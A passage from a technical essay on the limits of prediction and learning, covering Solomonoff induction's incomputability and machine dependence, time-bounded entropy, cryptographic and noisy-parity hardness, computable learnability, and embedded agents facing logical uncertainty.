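The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is the ratio M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is the sequence x followed by a 1. Our estimates of both numbers increase over time, so the estimated ratio can rise or fall. Suppose the estimates so far are 0.02 for M(x1) and 0.05 for M(x), which gives a prediction of 0.4. If we then find programs with a total weight of 0.03 that print x followed by a 0, the prediction falls to 0.25. Finding more programs that print x followed by a 1 would raise it again.

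Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, proved that these predictions are not semi-computable. Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof. Suppose a program could approach the predicted probability of a 1 from below. We write 1s until the program's estimate for another 1 passes one half, then write a 0, and repeat. Each run of 1s must end, because a sequence that continued with 1s forever would be computable, and the predictor converges on every computable sequence. The resulting sequence is computable too. But the predictor gives 1 a probability above one half just before each of the infinitely many 0s, so it does not converge on this sequence, which is a contradiction.

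The predictions are limit-computable, which means a program can produce a series of estimates that eventually settles on the right value. Leike and Hutter compare this to an anytime algorithm, which we can stop at any time to get a preliminary answer. The answer is close if the algorithm has run long enough, but we do not know how long that takes.

In practice, we would have to decide when to stop the computation. Sterkenburg points out that if a computable rule decides this, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no computable rule decides it, it is misleading to suggest that the method is within reach because it is computable in the limit.

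Allowing all limit-computable predictors does not solve the problem either, because Putnam's construction works again at that level and at every higher level of the standard hierarchy of computability. Turning M into a proper measure does not help. Solomonoff's method of rescaling M leaves it limit-computable. Removing the programs that print only finitely many bits produces a measure that is not even limit-computable for some universal machines.

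### How complex must a powerful predictor be?

A more modest goal is a computable predictor that learns every simple sequence. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, measured the complexity of a sequence or predictor by the length of the shortest program that computes it. His predictors output a definite next bit, and they learn a sequence if they make only finitely many mistakes on it. He allowed them unlimited time, memory and data.

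Some short programs can learn very complex sequences. A predictor that always answers 0 learns any sequence that ends in endless 0s, however complex its beginning. But no short program can learn all sequences up to a high level of complexity. For any predictor p, there is a sequence in which every bit is the opposite of p's prediction. A program can generate this sequence by running p and reversing each prediction, so the sequence's complexity is at most a constant number of bits greater than p's. Because p predicts every bit wrong, it can learn all sequences of complexity up to n only if this one has complexity above n. The complexity of p must therefore be at least n minus a constant.

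Predictors of about that size do exist. One such predictor stores h, the number of programs of at most n bits that print infinite sequences. After seeing k bits, it runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 bits. It then predicts the next bit using the first of these that agrees with the data. Once k is large enough, only the h programs with infinite output print k + 1 bits, and any of them that agrees with the data prints the right sequence. Storing h takes at most n + 1 + 2log₂(n + 1) bits, or about 1,021 bits for n = 1,000. No short subroutine can calculate h instead, because the predictor would then be short too, which we have just seen is impossible.

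Legg also found that beyond a certain n, we can't prove that any predictor has this ability. Suppose a program searches through all proofs in some formal system for a theorem that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, and then prints that predictor. Describing the search program takes only about log n bits plus a constant. If the search succeeded, the predictor could be described in about the same number of bits, which is far below n when n is large. The system therefore contains no such proof if it is consistent. Legg estimates that the limit is on the order of 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system and machine.

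The sequences that cause this difficulty take an extremely long time to compute. One fixed predictor learns every sequence for which some program prints the nth bit within 2ⁿ steps, for all large n. It runs every program of at most n bits for 2^(n+1) steps, so it is impractical, but its description is short. Legg's limit still holds when the predictor's running time is bounded, because reversing a prediction takes almost no extra time. The theorem therefore also holds for measures of complexity that include running time.

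### Is nature computable?

Whether Solomonoff's prior contains the truth depends on whether a program can calculate nature's probabilities. The physical Church-Turing thesis, in a simple form, is that every physical process is computable. Sterkenburg considers this hard to evaluate. He quotes the statistician Schervish, who joked that, as far as he knew, nature did not share statisticians' computability restrictions.

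The prior can contain the truth even when the data are random. An endless series of fair coin tosses is almost certain to be incomputable, because there are only countably many computable sequences. But the measure that gives each toss a probability of one half is computable, so the prior includes it. No predictor can expect a loss below one bit per toss.

M may predict well even when the true probabilities are incomputable. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, considers a coin whose probability of heads, r, is a number that no program can calculate. The true measure is outside the prior, and M assigns probability zero to some event that is certain for this coin, so Blackwell and Dubins's theorem does not apply. M still predicts successfully because it includes every coin with a rational bias, some of them arbitrarily close to r. If r is about 0.3, encoding a million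 tosses using the nearest multiple of 0.001 takes less than one extra bit on average, and identifying that multiple takes about ten bits. As in the first section, a class without the truth can still contain a good enough approximation, but an incomputable process need not have a computable approximation this good.

The regret bound lets us avoid the question of whether nature is computable. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make this point in *Embedded World-Models* about AIXI, an agent that uses Solomonoff's prior to choose actions. Although AIXI's prior is over computations, its predictive loss is bounded relative to any computable predictor. They therefore describe AIXI as assuming that all possible algorithms are computable, rather than that the world is.

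This prior can be justified in two ways. If we assume that the world is computable, we get realizability and convergence to the true probabilities. We can instead assume only that the competing prediction methods are computable, which gives us low regret against them even if they all predict badly. The second assumption is much easier to defend, because people who design prediction methods have to run them on computers.

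Sterkenburg objects that the second justification undermines itself. If only computable prediction methods count as available, the mixture is not available, even though it would do at least about as well as any method that is. If incomputable methods are allowed, he sees no reason to prefer Levin's semi-measures to the simpler mixture over computable measures, which makes a more natural assumption about the data and does not leak probability.

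### The choice of universal machine

Like Kolmogorov complexity, Solomonoff's prior depends on the programming language, or equivalently on the universal machine. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) gives the example of predicting the next bit after a series of zeros. In Python, the program for endless zeros is shorter than the program for ten zeros followed by ones. But a prior based on a language with the second pattern built in could favor a 1 after ten zeros, and nothing in the theory makes Python the better choice.

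Defenders of universal priors usually cite the invariance theorem when critics object that the prior depends on the choice of universal machine. Any universal machine can run programs written for another if we add an interpreter, so switching machines lengthens the shortest program for a sequence by at most the interpreter's length. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the number of wrong predictions on a computable sequence is at most a multiple of its complexity, so switching machines changes this bound only by a constant.

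We can see what the constant means by building a bad prior. Leike and Hutter prove that a universal prior stays universal if we mix in another semi-computable hypothesis. Suppose the new prior puts 0.1% of its weight on M and 99.9% on the hypothesis "ten zeros, then ones forever". After ten zeros, it assigns a probability of at least 99.9% to the next bit being 1. If the next bit is 0 instead, the added hypothesis is ruled out and the new prior agrees with M from then on. Over the whole sequence, the new prior's log loss exceeds M's by at most log₂ 1,000, or about ten bits.

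A worse choice of machine can do more damage, because the constant has no upper limit. Leike and Hutter note that if the shortest program for a sequence is longer than m bits, we can't guarantee fewer than m errors, and we can choose a machine on which all programs are that long. Sterkenburg explains that the order of the choices matters. For two fixed machines, the difference in complexity per symbol goes to zero as a sequence grows, but if we fix the sequence first and then choose the machines, the difference can be as large as we like. People with a finite amount of data are in the second situation unless they have an independent reason to prefer one machine. The problem is more serious for AIXI. Leike and Hutter show that a bad machine can distort its behavior indefinitely.

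Neth argues that the usual defenses of Solomonoff induction conflict. When critics object that the prior depends on the choice of machine, defenders reply that different Solomonoff priors eventually converge. When critics object that the prior can't be computed, defenders reply that it has computable approximations. But different computable approximations do not always converge with each other, so someone who relies on them cannot also use convergence to argue that the choice of machine doesn't matter.

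### No universal method, or the best one relative to what we know?

In March 2026, Sterkenburg concluded that there is no universal prediction method. Some defenders of the Solomonoff-Levin approach see it as a good compromise between Putnam's two conditions, since it is almost computable and covers a little more than the computable sequences. Sterkenburg replies that if the conditions are requirements, a method must meet both.

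He also doubts that the theory supports Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple hypotheses. We can define the same class of universal priors by feeding the machine random bits from any of many other computable distributions instead of fair coin flips. The direct link between short programs and high probability then disappears, but the predictions are just as reliable. They are reliable because the prior gives enough weight to every hypothesis in the class, so it is unclear what simplicity adds.

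Sterkenburg also rejects Solomonoff induction as a gold standard for practical methods to approximate. For any computable predictor, we can choose a universal machine and a limit on computation that make the predictor count as an approximation. And every approximation loses the universal reliability that was the reason for choosing the standard. Sterkenburg thinks the only advice left is to include as many hypotheses as possible, and that studying the inductive bias every computable learner must have would be more useful.

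In September 2026 Ebtekar and colleagues defended a version of Solomonoff induction that depends on what the learner already knows. They give the universal machine access to a store of background information, q, such as a snapshot of the World Wide Web. A program that uses a published language model can then be short, because it can point to the model in q instead of containing its weights. The store also addresses the choice of machine, because if we have access to a more suitable programming language, its interpreter is in q and a short program can point to it.

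They bound the regret of this learner against a predictor with program p by

(the learner's loss given q) − (its loss given both q and p) + a constant.

The constant depends only on the original machine. The proof uses the fact that a learner with access to p can run p and therefore do at least about as well as p. The difference between the two losses is the algorithmic mutual information between p and the data, which measures how much p would help a learner that already had q.

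This bound can be much lower than the length of the program. Suppose a 1,000-bit program also uses a million random bits unrelated to the data. The simple mixture bound, applied to the program and its random bits together, would allow a regret of about 1,001,000 bits. The new bound is at most about 1,000 bits on average, plus a constant. A program that contained next year's stock prices could beat the learner by a wide margin, but nobody could write it today except by luck. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that, on average, a short program cannot create useful information about the data that is missing from q, even if it uses randomness.

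Their theorem improves on the older bound because it counts only the relevant information that the learner lacks. It does not show that q is a good guide to the future. They accept that the learner may predict badly, and claim only that no realistic alternative would do substantially better. Their answer to the choice of machine is also incomplete, because the bound still includes a constant for the original machine. They say that we can choose a machine that makes the constants in their theorems small, but this only limits the regret, and two learners with different machines can still disagree.

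The two papers agree on most of the mathematics, including Putnam's argument and the incomputability of the ideal learner. They disagree about whether the ideal helps us understand or improve real learners. Ebtekar and colleagues cite early signs that modern neural networks favor functions with short programs, and they mention that Grau-Moya and colleagues trained a network to imitate Solomonoff induction using the output of random programs. But they add that the training data alone cannot explain the network's success on new inputs, because of the no-free-lunch theorems.

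Sterkenburg discusses an experiment in which Mingard and colleagues sampled random weights for a network and found that simple functions were more common. They measured simplicity with the Lempel-Ziv compression algorithm as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. Sterkenburg accepts that this finding may be important but sees it as evidence of one particular bias. It does not show that the bias approximates a universal one, since every predictor favors short descriptions in some code.

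Ebtekar and colleagues recommend their regret bound as a goal for general-purpose AI systems, at least when the systems have far more computing power than the predictors they compete with. This condition excludes the predictor in Putnam's argument, which needs about as much computing time as the learner it defeats.

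## Why can a computable truth still be out of reach?

A prior over all programs contains every computable truth, but a real learner has limited memory and time. The true hypothesis may be too large to store or too slow to run, which puts it outside the set of hypotheses the learner can use. It may also be in that set but too hard to find, in which case the learner still has to predict without it.

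### Too large to store

A model stored in 10¹² bits (125 gigabytes) can represent at most 2^(10¹²) functions, one for each possible state of its memory. A yes-or-no function of 100 binary inputs assigns an answer to each of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) input combinations. There are 2^(2¹⁰⁰) such functions, and storing an arbitrary one takes 2¹⁰⁰ bits, about 10¹⁸ times the model's memory.

Accepting a rough approximation hardly helps. Suppose all inputs are equally likely and we accept a risk of up to 40%. Each stored function then approximates at most 2^(0.971 × 2¹⁰⁰) others within that risk. Together, the stored functions cover less than one part in 2^(10²⁸) of the functions we might need.

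A function can also be stored as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. Each gate computes one of 16 possible functions and takes each of its two inputs from one of the 100 original bits or from another gate, so there are at most (16(s + 100)²)^s circuits with s gates. If s is 2⁹², or about 5 × 10²⁷, this is roughly 2^(0.73 × 2¹⁰⁰), a tiny fraction of the 2^(2¹⁰⁰) possible functions. Almost every function of 100 binary inputs therefore needs more than 2⁹² gates. Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that almost all functions of n binary inputs need circuits with on the order of 2ⁿ/n gates.

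These counts don't settle the question, because the functions we meet in practice need not be drawn uniformly at random. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Samplability makes learning easier*, note that we can assume these functions are efficiently computable. The VC dimension of the class of circuits with s gates is at most about s, ignoring logarithmic factors. So if the true circuit is reasonably small, a reasonable number of examples is enough to identify a good approximation, and the remaining difficulty is the computation needed to find it.

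Blanc and colleagues also show that the VC dimension can exaggerate how much data a learner needs. In their construction, the hypotheses can label the members of a large set of inputs in any way, but must label everything else 0. The VC dimension equals the size of the set, so some distributions would require exponentially many examples. Those distributions must spread their probability over many members of the set, but Blanc and colleagues choose the set so that no small circuit can generate such a distribution. A small circuit can do little better than memorize a few members and draw from those, which the learner can memorize too. The class is therefore easy to learn from any data that an efficient process could produce.

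### Too slow to run

A short program can take too long to run. Suppose we label a chess position 1 if White can force a win and 0 otherwise. A short program could compute this label by searching every line of play to the end, but nobody could wait for the answer. A practical program has to estimate the label from features such as the number of pieces each side has left, so it is sometimes wrong.

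The practical program may also be longer than the exact one. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned chess from the rules alone. The rules and the learning algorithm have short descriptions, but the trained network contains megabytes of information.

They propose a way to measure what a learner with limited computing time can extract from data. Consider all programs that can both generate data and calculate their probabilities within a time limit T. Choose the program P that minimizes

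length of P + expected log loss of P on the data,

with both measured in bits. The length of the chosen program is the data's epiplexity, which measures structure that the learner can use. Its expected loss is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random. Suppose that three programs are available for a million bits of data.

| Program | Length | Expected loss | Total | Running time |
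|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin flips | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 | Short |
| Approximate rules | 50,000 | 800,000 | 850,000 | Moderate |
| True program | 300 | 0 | 300 | Too long |

If the time limit rules out only the true program, the approximate rules have the lowest total. The epiplexity is then 50,000 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 800,000 bits. The best model the learner can run within the limit is false, and it is over 160 times as long as the true program. Without the time limit, the true program has the lowest total, so the epiplexity falls to 300 bits and the time-bounded entropy to zero.

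Finzi and colleagues tested these ideas on elementary cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, and a fixed rule sets a cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbors. The rule is a table with eight entries, so there are 256 possible rules. The researchers trained language models to predict the state of a random row of 64 cells after 48 steps.

| Rule | Training loss | Apparent randomness | Learnable structure |
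|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Falls quickly, then levels off | Low | Low |
| 30 | Does not improve | High | Low |
| 54 | Keeps falling with more computation | Medium | High |

All three rules are equally short, and because they are deterministic, the Bayes risk is zero for each. An ordinary program can compute the exact answer for rule 30 with 64 × 48 = 3,072 table lookups. The result therefore shows that these networks could not learn to compute the answer in the form the experiment required, not that rule 30 would look random to every efficient learner.

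Another experiment compared two kinds of model on rule 54. One predicted the final row directly, while the other wrote out intermediate rows first, which takes more computation but lets the model apply the simple rule repeatedly. On small computing budgets, the direct model did better, and its epiplexity generally rose as the budget grew. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step model suddenly did better, and both epiplexity and total description length fell sharply.

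Finzi and colleagues think the step-by-step model had probably learned the exact rule, while the direct model had to learn approximate rules about patterns that travel along the row and collide. The drop in description length supports this explanation but does not show what either network learned. They expect such drops to be uncommon with natural data, where more computation usually reveals more structure.

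Measurements of epiplexity are estimates because nobody can search all programs. The easier method, which uses the area between a network's loss curve and its final loss, is not rigorous. It usually gives values several times higher than a more careful method that takes two to ten times as much computing. The two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order, so the estimates are more useful for comparisons than as exact bit counts. The theory is also incomplete. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if standard cryptography is secure, epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, but this is much slower than the growth they see in some natural data.

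### A deterministic world that looks random

Cryptography provides a stronger example than rule 30. A pseudorandom generator turns a short random string (the seed) into a much longer one that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from coin flips with more than a negligible advantage. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows at most as a polynomial in the seed's length, and an advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in that length. In 1982, Andrew Yao showed that a generator meets this definition exactly when no efficient algorithm, given the bits so far, can guess the next one correctly noticeably more than half the time.

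Software uses generators like this every day. Finzi and colleagues describe one in Jax, a machine learning library. It encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, using the seed as the key.

Suppose an environment produces a million bits from a secret 256-bit seed. Anyone with the seed can predict every bit. A Bayesian with unlimited computing power could start with equal probability on all 2²⁵⁶ seeds and rule out those that disagree with the data, for a total log loss of at most 256 bits. But a computer testing 10¹⁸ seeds a second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try them all. If the generator is secure, an efficient predictor has a log loss of almost one bit for each bit of output, or about a million bits in total. Finzi and colleagues prove that for n bits of output, the time-bounded entropy is at least n − 2 bits, less a negligible amount, while the epiplexity is at most a constant plus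 a negligible amount.

This is a failure either to run the truth or to find it, depending on what we count as the hypothesis. If each hypothesis is the generator with a particular seed, the learner can store and run the true one but cannot find it. If the hypothesis is the probability distribution over outputs when the seed is random, the learner can write it down and sample from it but cannot calculate its probabilities. An efficient learner that models the bits as coin flips is misspecified in sense (c), but no other efficient model would predict noticeably better. The error matters if the learner bets against someone who has the seed.

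Finzi and colleagues studied a small version of the seed search. They ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells, hid h of the starting bits, and trained a language model to predict the result. The loss approached h bits, the lowest possible value, but the computation needed to get there grew exponentially with h. We would expect this if the network had learned to check all 2^h possible values of the hidden bits.

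Limited computation can also make the order of the data matter. If a text gives two large primes and then their product, an efficient model can predict the product exactly, but if the product comes first, predicting the primes requires factoring it. In ordinary probability theory, the total entropy is the same in either order, but Finzi and colleagues prove that the total time-bounded entropy can differ, assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. They also prove that no efficient model that fits such a function in the easy direction can satisfy Bayes' theorem. A learner with limited time may therefore be unable to make all its conditional probabilities consistent with each other.

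The first section gave Valiant's argument that secure codes make the class of small circuits impossible to learn efficiently. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed in 1989 that the same is true of simpler and more familiar classes, such as Boolean formulas and finite automata. If problems such as factoring large numbers are infeasible, no efficient learner can guarantee predictions even slightly better than guessing for these classes, whatever form its hypotheses take.

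These results rest on unproven assumptions. A proof that pseudorandom generators exist would also show that P ≠ NP. Blanc and colleagues recall Valiant's observation that if fast randomized algorithms could solve every problem in NP, then every class of polynomial-size circuits would be efficiently learnable in the realizable case. They also cite a 1993 result by Blum, Furst, Kearns and Lipton that if no functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, learning is easy on average when efficient processes generate both the inputs and the target function. Secure cryptography is therefore possible if and only if some learning problems are hard on average.

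### Finding a parity

A parity function checks a fixed subset of the input bits and outputs 1 if an odd number of those bits are 1. A hallway light with a switch at each end is a parity of two bits. With n input bits there are 2ⁿ parity functions, and all of them are easy to store and run.

Without noise, they are also easy to learn. *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms* describes the standard method, which treats each example as an equation. For three input bits, let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be 1 if the corresponding bit is in the subset and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the input 110 has label 1, 011 has label 1 and 111 has label 0. Then

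- s₁ + s₂ = 1
- s₂ + s₃ = 1
- s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0

where we keep only the remainder after dividing by 2. Adding the first and third equations gives s₃ = 1. The second then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1. This is Gaussian elimination, which a computer can do quickly even for thousands of bits. For 1,000 bits, 1,010 random examples identify the subset with probability above 99.9%.

Now suppose random noise flips each label with probability 25%. Adding equations combines their errors, so the sum of ten equations is right only 50.05% of the time. We could instead solve 1,000 randomly chosen examples and hope none of their labels were flipped, but the chance of that is about one in 10¹²⁵.

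The learner has enough data long before it can find the answer. On average, the true parity disagrees with 25% of the noisy labels and every other parity disagrees with 50%. By Hoeffding's inequality, 23,000 examples are enough to identify the true one with 99% confidence by checking all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, but that many checks are infeasible. Improving a guess gradually doesn't work either, because any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs. A guess that is wrong about one bit of the subset therefore fits the labels no better, on average, than one that is wrong about hundreds.

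In *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, Blum, Kalai and Wasserman (2003) gave a faster method that adds fewer equations together, so less noise builds up. It divides the input bits into blocks. For each block but the last, it sorts the examples into groups that agree on that block and adds one example in each group to the others, which turns the whole block to zeros. With five blocks of 200 bits, four rounds leave sums of only 16 examples, which are right slightly more than half the time. A majority vote over many such sums then reveals one bit of the subset. But finding enough matching blocks takes more than 2²⁰⁰ examples in this case. In general, both the running time and the number of examples are 2^(O(n/log n)), which is only slightly better than exponential.

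*On learning k-parities with and without noise* (2015) still described this as the fastest known running time, and *On the Hardness of PAC-learning Stabilizer States with Noise* (2021) described the best known algorithm as slightly subexponential. In August 2026, *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* assumed in a proof that the problem is hard. Nobody has proved that a fast algorithm is impossible. *Quantum approaches to learning parity with noise* (2026) notes a clear similarity between this problem and learning with errors, which uses arithmetic modulo a larger number.

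Noisy parity is realizable in sense (b), because the true parity reaches the Bayes risk. If the model includes the flip rate, the problem is also realizable in sense (c). The learner lacks only a fast way to find the right member of its class.

Even without noise, a learner may need extra data to save time. Suppose we know that the subset contains 10 of 10,000 bits. About 130 examples are almost certain to be enough to identify it, but the fastest algorithm known in 2015 for so few examples took time roughly proportional to the number of ways to choose five of the 10,000 bits, about 8 × 10¹⁷. With slightly more than 10,000 examples, Gaussian elimination finds the subset quickly. *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms* gives a fast method that needs on the order of n^(1−1/k) examples for a subset of k out of n bits, or about 4,000 here, ignoring constants.

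### When no halfspace is perfect

A halfspace is a rule that multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and predicts 1 if the sum is above a cutoff. Each labeled example gives a linear inequality that the weights and cutoff must satisfy. If some halfspace labels every example correctly, linear programming can find one in polynomial time.

If no halfspace classifies every example correctly, the inequalities can't all be satisfied, and the learner has to choose which to violate. The number of examples needed is still manageable. The class of halfspaces in 100 dimensions has VC dimension 101. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the optimal rates from the third section, without their constants, give about 10,000 examples in the realizable case and a million in the agnostic case. But the number of ways to choose which examples to get wrong grows exponentially with the number of examples.

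Kearns and colleagues showed why a proper agnostic learner has to solve this optimization problem. Suppose we want the halfspace that makes the fewest mistakes on 200 different labeled points. Let D be the uniform distribution over these points, and run the learner with ε = 1/201. Every halfspace's risk under D is a multiple of 1/200, so one whose risk is within 1/201 of the minimum must attain the minimum. An efficient proper agnostic learner would therefore find the best halfspace for any set of points. Kearns and colleagues gave a similar reduction for conjunctions, rules that predict 1 only when every condition in a list holds, as evidence that even these are hard to learn agnostically.

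In 2006, Guruswami and Raghavendra, and separately Feldman and colleagues, proved that it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that labels even 51% of the points correctly when some halfspace labels 99% correctly. Amit Daniely showed in 2016 that improper learners, which can use other kinds of predictors, also face this problem in the worst case. If no efficient algorithm can certify that certain random systems of parity equations are far from solvable, then no efficient learner can guarantee a risk noticeably below one half, even if the best halfspace has a risk of 1%.

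The equivalence between realizable and agnostic learning therefore fails once we count running time. Hopkins and colleagues use halfspaces to explain why their reduction must be slow unless P = NP. In the threshold example, the reduction had to try only 739 labelings of 738 inputs, but halfspaces in 100 dimensions can label 738 points in more than 10¹²⁵ ways.

These are worst-case results, and some kinds of imperfect data are much easier. Blum, Frieze and colleagues showed in the 1990s that halfspaces are efficiently learnable when the only noise is that each label flips with the same probability. No known fast method can learn parities with that kind of noise. Halfspaces become hard to learn when the labels depart from the best rule in an arbitrary pattern, as they can when the truth is outside the class. Restricting the inputs can also help. In 2005, Kalai and colleagues gave an agnostic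 algorithm for halfspaces that runs in polynomial time for any fixed ε when the inputs have certain distributions, such as the uniform distribution on a sphere.

A weaker guarantee is also possible. Kearns and colleagues note that if a class is efficiently learnable from error-free data, an efficient algorithm can find a hypothesis whose risk is at most on the order of d times the best-in-class risk, where d is the VC dimension. If d is 101, a best risk of 0.0001 gives a bound of about 0.01, ignoring constants, but a best risk of 0.01 gives a bound above 1, which guarantees nothing.

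### When no program can learn the class

*On Learnability with Computable Learners* (Agarwal, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) shows that a finite VC dimension no longer guarantees that a class is learnable when both the learner and the predictors it outputs must be computable, even if running time is unlimited.

One of their examples uses a numbered list of all programs. The hypothesis hᵢ outputs 1 on 2i, and also on 2i + 1 if program i halts when given its own number as input. It outputs 0 everywhere else. Suppose the learner sees only the input 2i with the label 1. Only hᵢ fits, so a proper learner has to output it. We could then run hᵢ on 2i + 1 to find out whether program i halts on its own number. No program can determine this for every i, so the class has no computable proper learner. An improper learner can avoid this problem by outputting 1 on the inputs it has seen labeled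 1 and 0 elsewhere.

Sterkenburg (2022) proved in *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners* that another class has no computable learner of any kind. For each number s, the class contains a hypothesis h_s that outputs 1 on input x if program x halts within s steps when given its own number, and 0 otherwise. We can store h_s as the number s and run it in a limited number of steps. As s increases, outputs can change from 0 to 1 but never back, so the class works like a set of thresholds on halting times and has VC dimension 1.

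Sterkenburg's proof, like Putnam's, uses the learner to construct a case on which it fails. Suppose a computable learner exists and needs m examples to reach some modest accuracy and confidence. A computable version of the no-free-lunch theorem lets us calculate, for any 2m inputs, a labeling on which this learner fails. The learner succeeds on any labeling that a hypothesis in the class produces, so no hypothesis in the class can produce this one. We then write 2m programs that can refer to their own numbers. Each program calculates the bad labeling for these 2m numbers, halts if its own label is 1, and runs forever if its label is 0. Once s is large enough for all the halting programs among them to have finished, the hypothesis h_s produces exactly the bad labeling, which is a contradiction.

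In *Find a witness or shatter*, Delle Rose, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2023) proved that a class has a computable learner, possibly an improper one, exactly when there is some number k and a program that, given any k + 1 inputs, prints a labeling that no hypothesis in the class produces. For thresholds that predict 1 at or above a cutoff, the program can take two inputs and label the smaller one 1 and the larger one 0. For any pair of programs in Sterkenburg's class, at least one of the labelings "1, 0" and "0, 1" is impossible, but which one depends on which program halts first, and possibly neither ever halts. His proof shows that using more inputs does not solve this problem. Delle Rose and colleagues also found a class whose computable proper learners need a number of examples that grows faster than any computable function.

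A similar difficulty affects the class of all computable labeling functions. Its VC dimension is infinite, so Soloveichik (2008), in *Statistical Learning of Arbitrary Computable Classifiers*, let the learner decide when it had seen enough examples. He constructed a learner that succeeds, but proved that no computable learner can have one limit on the number of examples it uses across all distributions. The requirement that the learner be computable is the only reason for this impossibility.

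The examples of Agarwal and colleagues and Sterkenburg depend on arbitrary choices, such as how we number programs. Akbari and Harrison-Trainor (2024), in *Computable learning of natural hypothesis classes*, asked whether this was a coincidence. They call a class natural, roughly, if facts about it stay the same when we give every computer access to the same extra source of information. They prove that a natural class has a computable proper learner if it has finite VC dimension and a program can list its hypotheses. Without the listing condition, there are natural exceptions, but they are unlike the classes people try to learn in practice. Parities and halfspaces have computable learners, because a program can try every labeling of the sample that the class allows, so the obstacle to learning them is running time.

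## What changes when the learner is part of the environment it models?

The learners in the previous section had limited memory and time, but they were outside the world they were learning about. Demski and Garrabrant use the term "embedded agent" for a learner that is part of the world it models, as a robot or a trader is. Standard theories of rational choice assume that an agent can hold an exact model of its environment, or of every environment it might be in, and work out the consequences of each action. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an embedded agent cannot do this, because the world is larger than the agent and may also react to its predictions.

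### Can a part contain a model of the whole?

One argument that an agent can't model its environment in every detail is based on size. The agent is part of the environment, so such a model would have to include every detail of the agent. That self-model would be as big as the whole agent, leaving no room for the rest of the world.

In a world of 100 bits, 10 of which make up the agent, the agent has 1,024 possible states and the other 90 bits have 2⁹⁰, or about 10²⁷. Each state of the agent can stand for at most one state of the rest, so the agent can represent at most 1,024 of those 2⁹⁰ states exactly. But 1,024 is enough if the world is repetitive. For example, if the other 90 bits are always nine copies of the agent's 10, the agent's memory is an exact model of the whole world.

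Self-reproducing programs show that a self-model can be smaller than the thing it describes. The same trick works in English:

Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the instruction itself. The words in quotation marks make up only about half of the text, but they are enough to rebuild the whole text. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem extends the trick to all programs. We can rewrite any program so that it first obtains its own source code and then uses that code however we like.

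The size argument therefore fails for an agent's program, but it holds for the agent's memory if the memory records unpredictable events. Such a record cannot be compressed, so no part of the memory can describe the whole.

It also succeeds for detailed prediction. Suppose an agent simulates the whole world step by step, itself included, at twice the world's speed. After one hour, the simulation has reached hour two. By then the simulated agent's own simulation has reached hour four, the one inside that has reached hour eight, and so on. An hour of computing would have to simulate an unlimited stretch of history. The agent can avoid this only if the world allows shortcuts, as when we predict an eclipse without following every atom in the Moon.

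An embedded agent therefore has to leave out most details and use what Demski and Garrabrant call high-level models, which describe things like tables and chairs. It may need a more detailed model for some questions, and the two models may contradict each other. The contradiction may be harmless, since the high-level model is only an approximation, or it may mean that one of the models needs revising. A revision can remove something the agent cares about from its model of the world, which Demski and Garrabrant call an ontological crisis. They note that standard probability theory offers little guidance on moving between levels.

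### Knowing the laws but not their consequences

Demski and Garrabrant concede that, on some definitions, an agent smaller than the world could still have the right model of it. It might know the true physics and initial conditions but only be able to work out their consequences very roughly.

The cellular automaton Rule 110 is an example. Each cell in a row is 0 or 1. At each step, a cell becomes 1 if it or its right neighbor is 1, unless the cell and both its neighbors are all 1. In all other cases it becomes 0. An agent can store this rule and a starting row with a single 1. But if it needs a cell's value after 10³⁰ steps and has no shortcut, it has to simulate every step, which would take more than 30,000 years at 10¹⁸ steps a second.

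Such an agent could give the true environment a prior probability of 1. The problem would then be realizable in sense (d), the strictest of the first section's four senses for a Bayesian learner. Even so, the agent's guess about that cell might be no better than a coin toss. Demski and Garrabrant call this logical uncertainty, uncertainty about what one's beliefs imply.

Ordinary Bayesian theory leaves no room for logical uncertainty, because it assumes that a learner knows every consequence of its beliefs. Updating depends on this assumption, because a learner that cannot calculate the probability of an observation under a hypothesis does not know how much to change the probability it assigns to that hypothesis.

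Demski and Garrabrant explain that realizability fails when a learner treats mathematical facts like any other observations, starting with a prior over mathematical statements and updating on each new proof. By a consequence of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no computable probability distribution is consistent with everything that a sufficiently rich theory implies. A computable prior over mathematics therefore contains no correct hypothesis, and its probabilities can swing back and forth forever as new proofs arrive.

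A small calculation shows how proofs of true statements can cause the swings. Let A be an open conjecture with probability 1/2. B and C are theorems that the learner has not yet seen proved, and it gives each of them probability 1/2, independently of everything else. Someone now proves "A implies B", which is true because B is true. This rules out the case where A is true and B is false, which had probability 1/4. The remaining cases have a total probability of 3/4, and the one where A is true has probability 1/4, so the probability of A falls to 1/3. The same person then proves "A or C", which rules out the case where A and C are both false, and the probability of A returns to 1/2. Neither proof is evidence about A. As long as the learner doubts some theorems, whoever chooses the order of the proofs can keep moving its opinion.

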